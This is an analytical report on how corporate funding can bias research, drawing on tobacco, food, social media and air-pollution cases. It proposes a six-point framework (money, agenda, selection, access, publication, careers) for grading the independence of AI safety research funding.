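These results bear on how to spend research money as well as on who controls it. A company could hand its whole research budget to an independent body and still publicise only the results it liked. This would do less damage if the body paid for a few large studies, which seldom point the wrong way by chance. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders do this, or that scientists running small studies pool their data before publishing. A pledge that pays for dozens of small, separate projects may look generous but mostly produce results the company can quote selectively.

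### Choosing how to look

The design of a study can make harm easy or hard to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the statistical standards in several studies of Facebook. In an early paper on users' well-being, Meta researchers accepted a benefit as real if a result that strong would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. When Meta and academics studied possible harm during the 2020 US election, they tightened the standard to allow for the number of outcomes they tested. In one of these studies, people who left the platform for a time were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The probability of a result that strong arising by chance was 1.5% before the adjustment and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, although it would have met the 10% limit used in the well-being paper.

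The contrast does not prove bias. Different people wrote the two papers more than a decade apart, and adjusting for many outcomes is good practice, because about one in twenty tests will pass the 5% limit by luck when there is no effect. But the example shows that researchers can apply defensible standards to benefits and harms and still make the benefits easier to establish.

The length of an experiment also matters. Many studies of social media ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks and then measure their mood or opinions. If the platform does harm over several years, a short break may not reverse it, so a finding of no change is weak evidence that the platform is harmless. Participants are also still surrounded by people who use the platform, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

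Companies can further narrow a study's design by limiting the data they provide. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, in which four outside labs receive Meta's data on teenage users but may not ask which content the teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside labs could do an excellent study with their data and still be unable to detect that problem. Meta has a legitimate reason to protect teenagers' privacy, so the restriction alone does not show that it wants to hide anything.

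### Diverting attention

Some sponsored research is accurate and useful but draws attention away from the sponsor's product. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which spent years funding research on exercise and obesity. The company supported the Global Energy Balance Network, a research group that presented exercise as the best way to lose weight. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, but the company's critics objected that the research shifted blame away from sugary drinks. They did not accuse the scientists of fraud.

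O'Connor and Freeborn explain why even a rational reader can draw the wrong conclusion. In their example, a cold and a high pollen count each make sneezing more likely, and someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance they have a cold. Sneezing raises that estimate to about 65%. If the person then learns that the pollen count is high, their estimate falls, because pollen may explain the sneezing. In the same way, strong evidence that inactivity causes obesity can lead people to think that sugary drinks matter less, even without new evidence about drinks.

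The tobacco industry used this approach repeatedly. Weatherall and colleagues note that the industry supported the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute researcher who convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. This finding was important for public health, but the industry valued it because other causes of lung cancer made the role of cigarettes look less clear. Cigarette companies also promoted research on air pollution, coal smoke and early marriage as causes of lung disease.

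It is hard to tell from a single grant whether a company's funding draws attention away from its own product, because public health needs research on subjects like asbestos and exercise whoever pays for it. The full list of funded projects is better evidence. If a soft-drink company's programme covers exercise, sleep and genetics but not sugar, the omission suggests distraction even if every project is excellent. A programme that studies only other causes of disease does not fulfil a research pledge.

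### Industry ties in social media research

Social media research is a useful comparison for AI because the companies being studied also control much of the data, and some of them develop AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had been funded by, worked for or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They called a tie disclosable if it fell within the three to five years covered by the journal's conflict-of-interest rules.

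They found that at least one author had a disclosable tie on 49% of the papers. Only 20% of the papers disclosed an industry link anywhere in the text, including affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

Only 21% of authors had any ties, and a small group accounted for most of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had worked with or received money from each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.919. It was high partly because most authors had no ties. But the connected researchers are also the prominent ones, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had ties.

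Prominent researchers also help decide what others can publish. Of the 80 academics who edited papers in the sample, 34% had a disclosable tie, and those with ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor. None of the published papers mentioned these ties. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues calculate that about one paper in five was free of industry ties at every stage. This figure is much less certain than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

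The papers' topics partly fit the idea of distraction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups by the sources each paper cited. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in the group on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in the group on how platforms work. The other three groups, on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, had about the expected share of papers with industry ties. Misinformation researchers often study why users share false headlines, which places responsibility more on users than on platform design.

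Industry may have favoured researchers who already studied users, or its support may have led researchers to that topic. Access to data could also explain the pattern, because companies have historically given outsiders far more information about what users post than about how their algorithms work. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also does not test whether papers with industry ties reach more favourable findings within a topic, so it does not measure a funding effect like those found in medicine.

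Other features of the method raise or lower the figures. A paper counts as tied to industry if just one of its authors has a tie, and a past collaboration with a Microsoft researcher counts even if the paper is about Facebook. This follows the journals' rules, but many such ties may have no influence. Public records, however, miss a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They have not released their dataset because it would identify individuals, so others cannot easily check the classifications. They also disclose modest ties of their own, including Microsoft support for a research centre that two of them belong to.

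### The Meta 2020 election studies

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, began a large project with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. The aim was to give the academics access that only the company could provide while keeping them independent. They took no money from the company, and Joshua Tucker, one of their two leaders, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". Meta said in its announcement of the first results, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence.

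The project also had a rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews with members of both teams. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said other collaborations should not copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, asked Wagner to explain the phrase.

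According to Wagner, the academics had the final say on the analysis and the content of the papers. They accepted some of the methods Meta staff suggested and rejected others. They had their own press team and successfully objected when Meta wanted to publish its own statement before the papers appeared. Some were long-standing critics of the company. The academics had much more freedom than most industry collaborations offer.

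Meta paid for the research and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It would not let the academics invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could study only changes such as turning off an account or showing posts in date order. The academics never had the raw data on individual users, and could only check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Meta told one team that it could not have data on who followed whom, but after a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that providing the data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew.

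The academics also came from a pool of researchers already willing to work with companies, although Meta did not pick each one. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the founders of Social Science One, a programme for partnerships between companies and academics, recommended the two leaders to Meta. The leaders then invited other members of the programme.

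Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner they expected those papers to show the smallest effects. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the experiments changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on political polarisation over about three months. Many headlines concluded that Facebook was not to blame. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that the platforms alone did little harm, and both Wagner and the journal *Science* objected that this went too far. Wagner accepts that there were innocent reasons for the order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. But publishing a paper on the whole flow of political information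 on Facebook first would have given the public a different initial impression.

A further problem emerged after publication. One experiment compared Facebook's normal feed with a feed in date order, and found over two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources in the date-order feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study, and that the published paper did not mention them. These measures reduced harmful content in the normal feed, so the experiment compared the date-order feed with an unusually clean version of Facebook. This weakens the claim that the algorithm protects users from bad sources, but gives less reason to doubt the polarisation result.

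The academics refused payment to protect their independence, but Meta's control of the platform was a stricter limit on it. The normal feed changed during the experiment, and no rule about grants would have helped them discover this. Wagner himself raised a drawback of refusing payment. These academics could use their universities' resources to pay for assistants and a press team, but researchers in poorer countries usually cannot.

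### What researchers know about AI

Nobody has measured a funding effect on the findings of AI safety research. Existing studies count industry ties and compare topics and citations, so they can show that the conditions for industrial selection exist, but not that it has changed what researchers in the field believe.

Bosten and Kleinberg found an industry-affiliated author on more than a quarter of language-processing papers. Their count covers employment but would miss a university researcher with a company grant. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations than other papers at leading AI conferences, and tend to cite one another. Their citation advantage resembles the advantage that sponsored researchers gain in Holman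 and Bruner's simulation. But it could also reflect better work, since companies may fund strong researchers and their money buys computing power for more ambitious experiments.

There is also some evidence on which topics researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with those from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. They paid less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias. The study also found gaps in research on misinformation, addictive features and use in medicine.

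This pattern clearly resembles the shortage of industry-linked research on how social media platforms work. Research on deployed products is more likely to uncover harm that a company is already responsible for. But there are other explanations. Developers have to test a model before they release it, and many of their researchers sincerely believe that the most serious dangers will come from future systems. The study also compares what companies and universities publish, so it gives no direct evidence about companies' grants to outside researchers.

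AI safety research uses varied enough methods for industrial selection to occur. Some researchers test whether an expert trying as hard as possible can get a model to do something dangerous, while others measure how often ordinary use goes wrong. Some look for flaws in current safety techniques, and others try to improve them. These approaches can give very different impressions of the same model, and capable people defend each of them. A developer could change the balance of published work by funding only one approach, without influencing any of its grantees. To detect this, an outsider would need to know which methods and topics the unsuccessful applicants had proposed, as well as what the successful ones published.

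## Six questions to ask of a funding arrangement

A sponsor can steer research in six areas: money, agenda, selection, access, publication and careers. An outsider can test a funding arrangement by asking one question about each area and answering it from documents rather than from anyone's assurance that the researchers are independent.

Parts of this procedure already exist. *What principles should guide interactions* (Cullerton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) collected 56 principles for researchers who deal with food companies. Most rested on opinion, and few came with guidance on applying them. *Building consensus on interactions between population health researchers and the food industry* (2019), by the same team, asked 100 researchers and 84 policy officers, funders and other stakeholders which principles they accepted, and counted 80% agreement as consensus. Agreement shows which terms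 researchers could ask for without seeming unreasonable, but it does not prove that a principle prevents bias. For AI, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) asks who controls the design, funding, computing and model access behind a test. None of these works combines the six questions. The list, the three grades and the percentage limits in the table are a new synthesis, and nobody has checked whether two readers would grade the same arrangement alike.

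| Question | Independent | Partial | Dependent | Documents to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money:** who pays, what share, for how long, and can they stop? | Under 10% of income, or payments the sponsor cannot stop or decline to renew | 10–50% of income, fixed for the project, with renewal up to the sponsor | Over 50% on those terms, or over 10% if the sponsor can stop paying mid-project | Accounts, tax filings, grant agreement |
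| **Agenda:** who sets the questions? | Researchers or an outside body | Sponsor names broad topics, researchers do the rest | Sponsor writes the questions or must approve each design | Call for proposals, study protocol |
| **Selection:** who picks the researchers? | A body the sponsor does not appoint | Outside reviewers rank applicants, sponsor picks from the top | Sponsor's staff | Bylaws, committee membership, programme terms |
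| **Access:** who grants and can revoke data, models and computing? | Researchers need nothing from the sponsor, or have a right it cannot cancel | Sponsor can cancel only on narrow, stated grounds | Sponsor can cancel or change access as it likes | Terms of use, data agreement |
| **Publication:** who can delay, edit or veto? | Nobody outside the research team | Sponsor can comment, or remove confidential details, within a fixed time | Sponsor can veto, rewrite or delay indefinitely | Grant and confidentiality agreements |
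| **Careers:** do recipients hope for jobs or equity from the payer? | No shares or jobs, and a waiting period before joining the sponsor | No shares or jobs, but no waiting period | Researchers hold shares in the sponsor, work for it or are discussing a job | Conflict-of-interest policy, personal declarations |

If no document settles a question, the grade should be "unknown". *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'*, a study of evidence that tobacco companies sent to a UK consultation, used a looser rule. It counted a source as independent if its funding statement mentioned no tobacco money, or if internet searches found no tie. That rule is practical for sorting a long list of publications, but if it were applied to private contracts, it would count researchers as independent when the terms of their funding were merely secret.

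### Money

The sponsor's share of income shows how much the recipient would lose if the sponsor left, and the length of the commitment shows how soon that could happen. The limits of 10% and 50% are rough. Most organisations could lose a tenth of their income without dismissing many staff, but few would survive losing half. The research group's budget is usually a better total to use than the whole organisation's, because a developer might supply 1% of a university's research income and nearly all the money for its AI safety group.

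A long commitment can also carry conditions. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International promised the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World $80 million a year for 12 years, according to *Heated tobacco products*. But *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* reports that the foundation's governing documents made the money conditional on its pursuing goals that matched the company's own. The announcement alone would have made the funding look secure.

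Even a gift the sponsor cannot take back eventually runs out. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust began with $130 million over six years. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI systems, notes that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A law that compels payment gives stronger protection. American companies, for example, must pay fees to the body that oversees their auditors.

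Checking the records of both payer and recipient helps show who pays. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, compared the company's published lists of researchers it funded with the studies that acknowledged its money. *The physical activity and nutrition-related corporate social responsibility initiatives* reports that the lists left out 471 authors of 128 studies. In Meta's case, the researchers' disclosures look incomplete. The company's research blog named more than a thousand people it had funded, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its support. Money that passes through an intermediary is harder to trace. *Conflicted and confused?* notes that British universities' bans on tobacco money are often unclear about whether they cover a body like the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World.

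### Agenda

A sponsor can suggest topics without controlling the agenda if someone else decides what to study. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers, takes its sponsors' advice on priorities but gives them no part in choosing studies. Its president explained this arrangement in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022).

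Researchers can also appear to control a study when they control only its contents. Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to set a test's rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from the authority to add material under those rules. In a 2025 exercise run by government AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. A developer could divide work with its grantees in the same way, letting them write the test questions while it decided which answers counted as failures. This division would appear in the study protocol but probably not in a press release.

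Even when applicants propose their own projects, the call may already have ruled out most topics, so it is worth reading alongside the winning proposals. Some restriction is reasonable, since a developer that has noticed a fault in its model has good reason to commission a study of it. In the survey by Cullerton and colleagues, 71% of researchers thought industry money should come with no designated purpose, a share that fell short of consensus.

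### Selection

A single sentence in a programme's terms can settle this question. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) reserved the company's right to accept or reject any proposal at its sole discretion. Donors ordinarily want this discretion, but it is all that industrial selection requires, and it counts as "dependent" under the grading rules above.

Open calls and expert panels can make selection look more independent than it is. An open call lets anyone apply but leaves the choice with the sponsor. A panel may only advise, or the sponsor may appoint its members. The bylaws should show whether either is the case.

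Another proposal is for industry to pay universities and let them choose the researchers. Only 32% of the researchers in the survey supported this, and many commented that their institutions had lower ethical standards than they did. 86% of the researchers wanted industry money pooled under a publicly accountable third party, as did 63% of stakeholders.

### Access

The cancellation clause is the important one. OpenAI's 2023 terms let the company end a grant immediately if it determined that the grantee's participation exposed "us or anyone else to risk of liability or harm". The clause was probably aimed at misuse, which is a real danger in research on hacking. But a report of a serious flaw could also expose a company to liability, and OpenAI would decide whether the clause applied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how the social media company X used such powers more harshly, telling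 some researchers to delete all the data they had gathered or pay $42,000 a month.

Access also has to last long enough to be useful. Adan and colleagues looked at the published terms of research access programmes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others, and found none that renewed automatically. A team that tests one model therefore can't be sure it will be able to test the next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access when the evaluators find something worrying.

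A large quantity of data or credits may hide problems with quality. Researchers in Social Science One waited almost two years for a dataset from Meta. They had produced several papers from it before it turned out to lack nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that the omission was deliberate, but outsiders had no other source to check the data against.

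### Publication

Researchers agree more strongly on the right to publish than on almost anything else. In the survey, 98% of researchers and all 84 stakeholders said the research side should keep full rights to publish every result, including those the funder dislikes.

Few AI developers put this right in writing. Adan and colleagues found that none of the commercial access programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish. OpenAI's 2023 terms were encouraging in that they gave the company no right to review papers and described the research as intended for release, but they also let OpenAI change the terms at any time. Another clause barred grantees from using the company's name without its approval, except to mention the award. The clause made no exception for a paper that names the model it tested, though it reads like a routine trademark rule.

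A short review before publication can be justified in AI research, because a paper might describe a way around a model's safeguards that the developer needs time to fix, or include a customer's data. The contract should limit the review to such matters and allow the researchers to publish when the review period ends. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that companies have a defined opportunity to respond to an evaluator's findings and that unresolved disputes stay visible in the record, so a company can object without changing the text.

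A right to publish also means little if the sponsor helped to write the paper. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* used internal documents to examine an industry-funded study of second-hand smoke. It argues that journals should require authors to disclose the sponsor's part in conducting the research and preparing the paper, as well as its funding.

### Careers

A researcher who hopes to work for a sponsor has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever the contract allows. Shares are the easiest tie to deal with. Under the AEF-1 standard for outside AI evaluators, people should stand aside if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company being tested. *Key Institutional Considerations* would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

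A researcher's hope of working for the sponsor is harder to document, because they can truthfully declare no ties a month before applying for a job there. The best available evidence is the number of a programme's former grantees who went to work for its sponsor. Even a high number is ambiguous, because few people can test frontier models and many of them have worked for developers.

Some ties are current and open. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a set of tests that the research community Masakhane designed in six African languages. The team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using free credits from OpenAI, and several authors worked for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these ties changed the results, but the careers grade would be "dependent".

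### Combining the grades

Averaging the grades lets strength at one control point make up for weakness at another, which is often wrong. Suppose an unwelcome finding has to get past all six points, with a 95% chance at each of five and a 20% chance at the sixth. The average is about 83%, but only about 15% of such findings would reach the public (0.95⁵ × 0.20), so the lowest grade describes this arrangement much better.

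Judging an arrangement by its lowest grade hides problems that add up. If a finding has an 80% chance of getting through each of the six points, the weakest link looks fairly strong, yet only 26% of findings get through all six. It also hides important differences between arrangements. Almost every direct company grant is "dependent" on selection, including those that leave researchers free to publish.

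It is therefore best to report all six grades, starting with the lowest and naming its control point. Adan and colleagues likewise avoid numerical scores, which they think would imply more precision than documents can support. In the twelve African projects they studied, controlling only a test's design never raised a team's independence above "partial", though they acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee this result.

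### Powers on paper and powers in use

A sponsor may hold a veto for years without using it. The sponsor's defenders can fairly say that this record matters more than the contract, but it omits studies that researchers never proposed because they expected trouble. The record also usually covers few unwelcome findings. A sponsor that blocked a quarter of such findings would still allow five in a row about 24% of the time.

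An arrangement that looks good on paper can be just as unreliable. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World presented itself as independent, but *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) followed the foundation's activities for four years and found marked similarities to earlier corporate attempts to influence science.

The grade should start from what the sponsor has the power to do, since the documents show this and a new programme has no record. Evidence of interference should then lower the grade. A clean record should raise the grade only if the sponsor did not block findings that seriously hurt it, and no higher than "partial" while the sponsor keeps that power.

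### Whether in-kind support counts as money

Leaving out in-kind support would miss many ties. In the survey of nutrition researchers, 29 of the 100 had received it from the food industry in the previous five years, while only 16 had received direct funding. But in-kind support is hard to value. A developer may value API credits at the price it charges customers, which can be far more than the credits cost the developer or than the researchers would have spent on them.

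One way to value non-cash support is to ask what the recipient would have to pay if it stopped. If credits cover a bill the researchers would otherwise pay, they count as money in the amount of that bill. Support that nobody sells, such as a model without its safety filters, has no useful price and belongs under access.

### A worked example

A hypothetical institute tests AI models on an income of $4 million a year. One developer gives it $1.2 million of that, or 30%, in a grant that comes up for renewal every year. The developer also supplies API credits that would cost the institute $500,000, and a version of its model without safety filters.

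| Control point | Terms | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 30% of income, fixed for a year at a time | Partial |
| Agenda | Institute chooses its own questions and methods | Independent |
| Selection | Developer's staff invited the institute to apply | Dependent |
| Access | Developer can withdraw the credits and the special model on 30 days' notice | Dependent |
| Publication | Developer has 60 days to request removal of confidential details | Partial |
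| Careers | Staff may not hold shares, but can join the developer at any time | Partial |

Counting the credits raises the developer's share to $1.7 million of $4.5 million, or 38%, which leaves the grade unchanged. The credits would have to be worth $1.6 million to bring the share to half. The institute has $600,000 in reserve, enough to replace the developer's cash for six months.

The 60-day review is a problem because it can overlap with the yearly renewal decision. If the institute finishes four reports a year at random times, there is about a 51% chance that at least one is under review on the day the developer decides whether to renew. The developer would then know of a finding that the public did not, and could end the grant before anyone saw a connection. The delay also makes the findings less useful. If the developer replaces its model every 120 days and the institute needs 45 days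 to test it and write the report, the review pushes publication to 15 days before the next model comes out.

Scoring "independent" as 2, "partial" as 1 and "dependent" as 0 gives the institute 5 points out of 12, an average just below "partial". Dropping the 60-day review would raise the average to exactly "partial", although the developer could still withdraw the model at any time. The score would improve more if an outside panel chose the grantees and the contract allowed the developer to withdraw access only for a security breach. Those two changes would raise the total to 8, with no grade below "partial", and would cost the developer little more than the panel itself.

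## The Health Effects Institute as a benchmark

The Health Effects Institute is a working precedent for an outside panel that chooses which researchers to pay. The Boston non-profit has spent vehicle makers' money on air pollution research since 1980, and its rules keep the companies out of almost every decision about a study. It has published findings that cost industry a great deal, so its record can be checked against its rules.

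### Origins

In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies had a poor relationship with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates air pollution. Greenbaum, who later ran the Health Effects Institute, described the research of that time as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. In 1978 and 1979 the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a way to produce research that both sides could trust, and they launched the institute in 1980.

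The Health Effects Institute's first chairman was Archibald Cox, who had been the special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal until President Nixon ordered his dismissal. Neither side could easily accuse Cox of bending to the people who had appointed him. He held the post until 2001, according to the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025).

The companies' decision to give up control is weaker evidence of good faith because the law required them to pay for testing anyway, and the EPA was unlikely to trust tests they ran themselves. The cigarette companies faced no such law in 1954.

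### From plan to published report

The EPA and the vehicle industry normally each supply half of the institute's core budget. They have to agree on its board of directors, so each side can block a candidate it considers partisan. The board appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors to approve them.

Every five years the institute writes a research plan with advice from sponsors and other interested groups. The research committee turns the plan into calls for proposals. The institute expects to issue about one call a year and to fund four to eight studies from each. Outside experts assess the proposals, the research committee chooses among them, and the board approves the funding after checking how the committee chose. HigherGov, a database of government awards, describes the process in its entry for the EPA's latest grant.

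When a study ends, the researchers must write a report on every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing. They may also publish in journals. The review committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, and the institute publishes the two together. Having a separate committee review the study is useful because scientists who picked a project and oversaw it for years have a stake in its success.

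The duty to report every analysis prevents the tactic that Weatherall and colleagues modelled, in which a sponsor pays for many small studies and releases only the ones it likes. The institute also has full access to the data behind each study and tries to share it with other researchers.

The Health Effects Institute takes no positions on policy. Greenbaum explained that the board feared that if the institute took a position, people would read its later results as support for it. Staying neutral makes the institute's findings easier for both sides to accept, but also prevents it from objecting when someone draws a poor policy conclusion from them.

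### Grades on the six control points

| Control point | Arrangement | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Money | In the year to June 2025, industry supplied 40% of income and the EPA 56%, with funding renewed every five years | Partial for industry, dependent for the EPA |
| Agenda | Sponsors advise on the five-year plan, and scientists write the calls and design the studies | Partial |
| Selection | A committee that the sponsors do not appoint chooses the studies | Independent |
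| Access | Most studies use health records and air measurements that the sponsors do not control | Independent |
| Publication | Sponsors have no part in reviewing reports, and the institute publishes all results | Independent |
| Careers | The institute requires disclosure of conflicts, but its rules on shares and later jobs are unclear | Unknown |

The grade for industry money depends on the assumption that companies commit for five years at a time. The 2025 annual report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers, so an average company supplies about 2% of the institute's income and could do serious harm only by leaving with the others.

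The institute's account of how it sets its research agenda gives it more independence than the EPA's account does. In 2000 the institute described itself as having "complete autonomy in setting its research priorities". The description of the EPA's 2025 grant gives the main objective as research on needs "identified by HEI's public and private sponsors". Both can be true if the sponsors' advice is not binding, but the institute has good reason to follow that advice because it has to ask the same sponsors for money every five years.

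The board is the weak point in the selection rules, because the sponsors agree on its members and it gives final approval. This does little harm while the EPA and the companies want different things, since neither can fill the board with allies. The gap on careers probably also matters less than it would in AI, because few university epidemiologists hope to work for a truck maker.

### The dispute over the Six Cities study

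The institute's best-known work is a check on two studies it had not funded. In 1993 Harvard researchers published the Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 adults in the north-east and Midwest for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1995 a study of 552,138 adults enrolled by the American Cancer Society found a 17% gap in death rates between the most and least polluted of the 50 cities that had data on fine particles (those no more than 2.5 micrometres wide).

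In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists urged the agency to get the original data released so that others could check the findings. Some argued that the public had a right to data gathered with federal money. Opponents of release countered that the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

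Critics also raised scientific objections. They suggested that smoking or lack of exercise might explain some of the deaths that the studies linked to pollution. They also pointed out that the researchers had pollution readings for only one to nine years, which might not represent people's long-term exposure.

In April 1997 a Harvard dean offered the Health Effects Institute the data from the Six Cities Study and asked it to organise a reanalysis. The American Cancer Society later did the same for its own study. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute chose the team. Its board appointed a panel of nine experts and ruled out anyone who had been involved in either study. Thirteen teams applied, and the panel checked the leading candidates for close ties to the original researchers, for work meant to advance a position on the particle limits, and for authorship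 of the EPA's own review of the evidence. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

All the parties signed a data agreement in March 1998. The original researchers kept ownership of their records, and Krewski's team had to store its copies in a secure computing facility and return or destroy them at the end. The original researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments on the results, but they did none of the reanalysis. An advisory board that included experts from industry and campaign groups commented on the plan. The agreement protected the participants' privacy, but outside critics had to rely on Krewski's team because they could not examine the records themselves.

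### What the reanalysis found

The team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few errors, but correcting them made no material difference.

| Study | Gap in fine particles between cleanest and dirtiest city | Original relative risk of death | Reanalysed relative risk | Rise in risk per 10 µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 µg/m³ | 1.26 | 1.28 | about 14% |
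| American Cancer Society | 24.5 µg/m³ | 1.17 | 1.18 | about 7% |

The relative risks compare the dirtiest city with the cleanest. The difference in pollution between those cities was not the same in the two studies, so the last column converts both results to the relative risk for an extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. The conversion assumes that each extra microgram raises the risk by the same proportion (1.28 to the power of 10/18.6 is about 1.14). The increase in risk estimated in the Six Cities study is then twice as large as in the other study. Both studies found a higher risk in more polluted cities, but they left a good deal of doubt about the size of the effect.

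Krewski's team then tested how robust the association was. It changed little when the team added exercise, lung function and marital status to the calculations, or when they replaced the American Cancer Society's pollution readings, which they could not audit, with a set they had compiled themselves.

Other changes to the analysis did weaken the association. When the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities study, the link with deaths became much smaller, though it remained statistically significant. In the American Cancer Society data, the link shrank when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, and also when it included sulphur dioxide, a gas released by burning coal and oil. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The institute's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind can prove causation.

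The reanalysis showed that the original researchers had reported their data accurately and that the link did not depend on a single method of calculation. It could not correct a bias shared by all the available data. HealthDay reported that Francine Laden and colleagues later extended the Six Cities study to 1998 and again found higher death rates with more exposure to fine particles.

### What the result cost the sponsors

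The finding removed one of industry's main arguments against the limits, that nobody independent had checked the science. Arnett (2010), in *The EPAs Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards Lung Disease and Mortality*, put the cost of the standards at around $70 billion a year. Arnett wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and believed the standards had no health benefit, so the figure may well be too high. But even a tenth of it would be more than 500 times the Health Effects Institute's income in 2025.

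Much of this cost fell on companies that were not core sponsors of the institute. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes the Six Cities findings as costly to the operators of fossil-fuel power plants. Vehicle makers, especially diesel engine makers, also had reason to fear tighter limits on particles, but their share of the cost was smaller than one might assume from the total.

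The result also suited the other main sponsor, since the EPA had based its limits on the two studies. A sceptic could therefore say that the institute had disappointed only half of its funders. But the institute later published work that was unwelcome to the EPA, which was defending limits on particles. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found a problem in the statistical model behind most studies of daily changes in pollution and deaths. The institute published corrected results in *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003). Paul Switzer, in comments on an EPA assessment, cited this work as evidence that estimates of harm depended heavily on how researchers allowed for the weather.

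### Pace, relevance and delay

The institute is slow. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the institute had completed 4 of 49 projects after six years, though it expected to report on 28 more by the end of 1986. A new organisation naturally has few finished studies, but long waits are still normal. In March 2025, the institute published a study of how the lockdowns of early 2020 affected air pollution and deaths. At the end of that year, 18 of the 31 unfinished studies in its annual report had reached the review stage. The Six Cities reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's offer to publication. An AI developer would probably replace a model several times in that period, so a body that tested AI models would need a much faster process.

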